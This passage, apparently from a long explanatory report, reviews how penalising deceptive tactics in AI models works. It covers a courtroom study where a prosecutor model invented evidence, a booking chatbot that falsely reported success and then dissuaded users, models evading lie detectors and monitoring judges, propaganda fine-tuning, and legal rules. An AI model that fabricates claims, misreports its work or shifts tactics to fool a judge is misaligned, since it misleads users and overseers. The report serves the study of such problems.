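The researchers also tested whether the prosecutor fabricated claims because it could not recognise them as invented. As belief-only training progressed, the models became worse at identifying the same invented claims, especially when asked mid-trial. The researchers therefore added training to distinguish real evidence from invented evidence. They included accurate paraphrases and real items with one detail altered, so that length and style would not reveal the answer.

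The models became almost perfect at this test but used about as many misaligned strategies as before. The penalty reduced those strategies but did little to improve detection. A prosecutor that can recognise a false claim still has a reason to make it if its reward depends only on what the juror believes.

### How the study checked its labels

In the main experiments, the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, acted as the juror, chose which example arguments were clean, identified the strategies to penalise and counted the strategies in the final results. If it tended to overlook some form of misrepresentation, the prosecutor could learn to use that form and the final count would miss it too.

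In a human check described in the appendices, doctoral students in natural language processing reviewed the judge's verdicts on all 11 misaligned strategies in 30 trials. They agreed with 95% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.81. That is high agreement, but seeing the judge's verdicts may have influenced the students.

The sample also includes no trials from models trained on belief alone, which supplied the main evidence of harm, or from step 200, where the researchers measured the largest reductions. Half of the sampled trials came from untrained models and half from penalised models at step 100.

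Replacing the juror with DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced similar trade-offs, so the prosecutor had not merely learned to exploit one juror. But the study reports strategy counts from only one judge, so the exact size of the reductions is uncertain, though they are too large to dismiss.

According to the appendices, the judge was unreliable when the prompt simply asked it to find fabricated evidence. So the researchers had it sort the prosecutor's statements into real items, false claims and other unsupported remarks, and counted only the false claims.

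### Does the tactic vanish or change form?

When a penalised label becomes rarer, the model may have stopped using the tactic or switched to a version that doesn't fit the label's definition. In the courtroom study, a statement counts as a false claim only if it adds a specific fact, such as a named person, a document, a date or a quantity, and doubtful cases do not count. A model trained to sell Somna under that definition might replace "A fifth trial, of 600 nurses, found the same" with "Wider clinical experience points the same way." The new sentence is just as unsupported, but the judge would probably not count it.

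The study's example of a penalised prosecutor shows another gap. In the theft case, the prosecutor no longer invents a confession, but in the two rounds reproduced in the appendix, it never mentions testimony that one defendant's wife had moved the missing bag herself. The juror's belief in guilt still reached 0.82. The omission carried no penalty, and the prosecutor was instructed to reveal evidence strategically, so the example does not show that the penalty caused the omission.

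Better judges cannot make up for faults missing from the list they apply. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with their stronger judge, judges that applied the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without the criteria preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

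Williams and colleagues found clear evidence of substitution. Their chatbot tried to book tickets for simulated users, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lies stopped, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. The experiment used a small 2024 model, but the incentive isn't specific to that model.

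Training against a detector can also produce real improvement. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a probe to flag deceptive answers while preparing training data, and rewarded undetected lies more than the truth. In some runs, the model evaded the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time, but in others it became honest. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught more lies, when training kept the model closer to its original behaviour, and when the model learned from fixed pairs of answers instead of trying out its own.

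A developer can check for evasion with a second judge. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the same replies with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge's scores rise faster, the model is probably learning to get high scores from that judge in particular. A constant bias in either judge would not widen the gap between their scores.

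Agreement between the two judges is weaker evidence, because in one study covered by *Checking the Checkers*, the trained model's outputs also fooled the judge used for checking. The developer should therefore have people read a sample of replies from the end of training, without telling them which come from the penalised model.

### Fine-tuning against propaganda

Jose and colleagues ran a small check of this kind. They asked Llama 3.1 to write propaganda supporting given claims, and their detector classified 77% of the articles as propaganda. Separate classifiers counted techniques such as loaded language, name-calling and appeals to fear.

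The researchers then fine-tuned the model in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning used only non-propaganda articles. The other two methods, DPO and ORPO, used pairs of articles on the same claim and trained the model to prefer the non-propaganda version. The researchers asked each model to write propaganda for 250 new claims.

| Model | Articles classified as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
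| Before fine-tuning | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

Two annotators read 50 of the ORPO model's articles without knowing their source. One classified 49 as non-propaganda, and the other classified all 50 as non-propaganda. This is good evidence that the model had stopped writing obvious propaganda and had not just learned to escape the detector. The model also learned from fixed examples, so it could not try different wordings on the detector during training.

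The check leaves some doubt about subtler tactics, because the annotators judged only whether each article was propaganda and the detectors didn't cover whataboutism or selective evidence. The detector that scored the results had also helped sort the articles used for the training examples, so the scores and the training examples could share the same mistakes. A model that stopped arguing for anything would also do equally well on these measures, but it would fail a user who wanted an honest campaign speech.

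Instructing a model to avoid propaganda was less effective than fine-tuning. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be factual and avoid propaganda, then asked it for propaganda, the detector still classified 99% of its articles as propaganda.

### Rewarding accurate beliefs

A developer could reward a model for leaving people with accurate beliefs, without using tactic labels. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap between the facts and what a simulated listener believes after each message. In its house-sale conversations, for example, a model estimates whether the buyer now thinks the house has a garage.

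This measure matched human judgements of deception better than the existing measures it was tested against. Training with it reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models.

The approach suits selective evidence because it doesn't require finding a suspicious sentence. A simulated reader of the Somna reply would probably conclude that most trials were favourable, which is false. But the developer must know the right answer and decide which beliefs to check, and so again faces the problem of choosing a reference set. A simulated reader may also draw different conclusions from a human one.

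### Separate judge agents

Walsh describes a proposal for companies to run "judge agents" alongside their AI systems. These separate models would criticise each output and raise counterpoints, so that employees don't have to do all the questioning themselves. The article reports no test of the idea.

A judge agent with its own search tool might find the six missing Somna trials. A judge that saw only the reply would have no more evidence than the user, and it might be swayed by confident wording, as the weaker judges in earlier debate experiments sometimes were. Models also tend to produce the same familiar arguments, so the judge's counterpoints might omit the unusual objection that matters.

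Someone must also decide what happens when the two models disagree. An employee who lacks the knowledge to check the original answer may be no better at checking the criticism. To test the proposal, a company could give employees a mix of sound and deliberately flawed replies, with and without a judge agent, and compare how often they reach the right decision, since counting the agent's objections would not show whether it helps them do so.

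### Rules an audit could test against

An auditor who finds a tactic still has to show that it breaks a rule. Published rules differ in how much the auditor must show beyond the tactic itself.

| Rule | What it covers | What a tactic label leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | False impressions created intentionally, including through true statements or selective framing; influence that exploits psychological weaknesses | That the model intended the false impression or exploited a weakness |
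| OpenAI's Model Spec (February 2025 version) | Steering users towards the model's own agenda, including by concealing facts or through selective emphasis | That the model was pursuing an agenda of its own |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | The impaired decision and the harm |
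| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) | Harmful manipulation as a systemic risk that signatories must assess for their most advanced models | The scale and severity of the risk |
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Models whose manipulative abilities someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially | How capable the model is of changing them |

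The developers' rules are the closest match for a tactic audit. If the model had the results of all ten Somna trials and presented only four, an auditor would have a plausible case under Anthropic's rule. Under OpenAI's rule, the auditor would also have to rule out an innocent reason for the omission, such as a request to be brief. Developers revise their rules, so an audit should record which version it used.

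Article 5 has a much higher threshold. Persuading someone to buy a harmless sleep supplement would probably not count as significant harm, but persuading them to stop taking essential medicine might. The article separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities related to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, when significant harm is likely.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left these bans in place. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* explains that the amendments removed nothing already in force and added two prohibitions, which apply from December 2, 2026. These concern sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

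Google DeepMind's framework covers dangerous capabilities, so a single misleading reply cannot breach it. The company added harmful manipulation to the framework in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the definition covers systematic and substantial changes to beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Tactic counts predict influence too weakly to show that a model can cause such changes, so an auditor would need experiments with people.

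Google DeepMind (2026) still described the manipulation level as "exploratory" in March. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the April update an improvement overall but notes that the framework relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.
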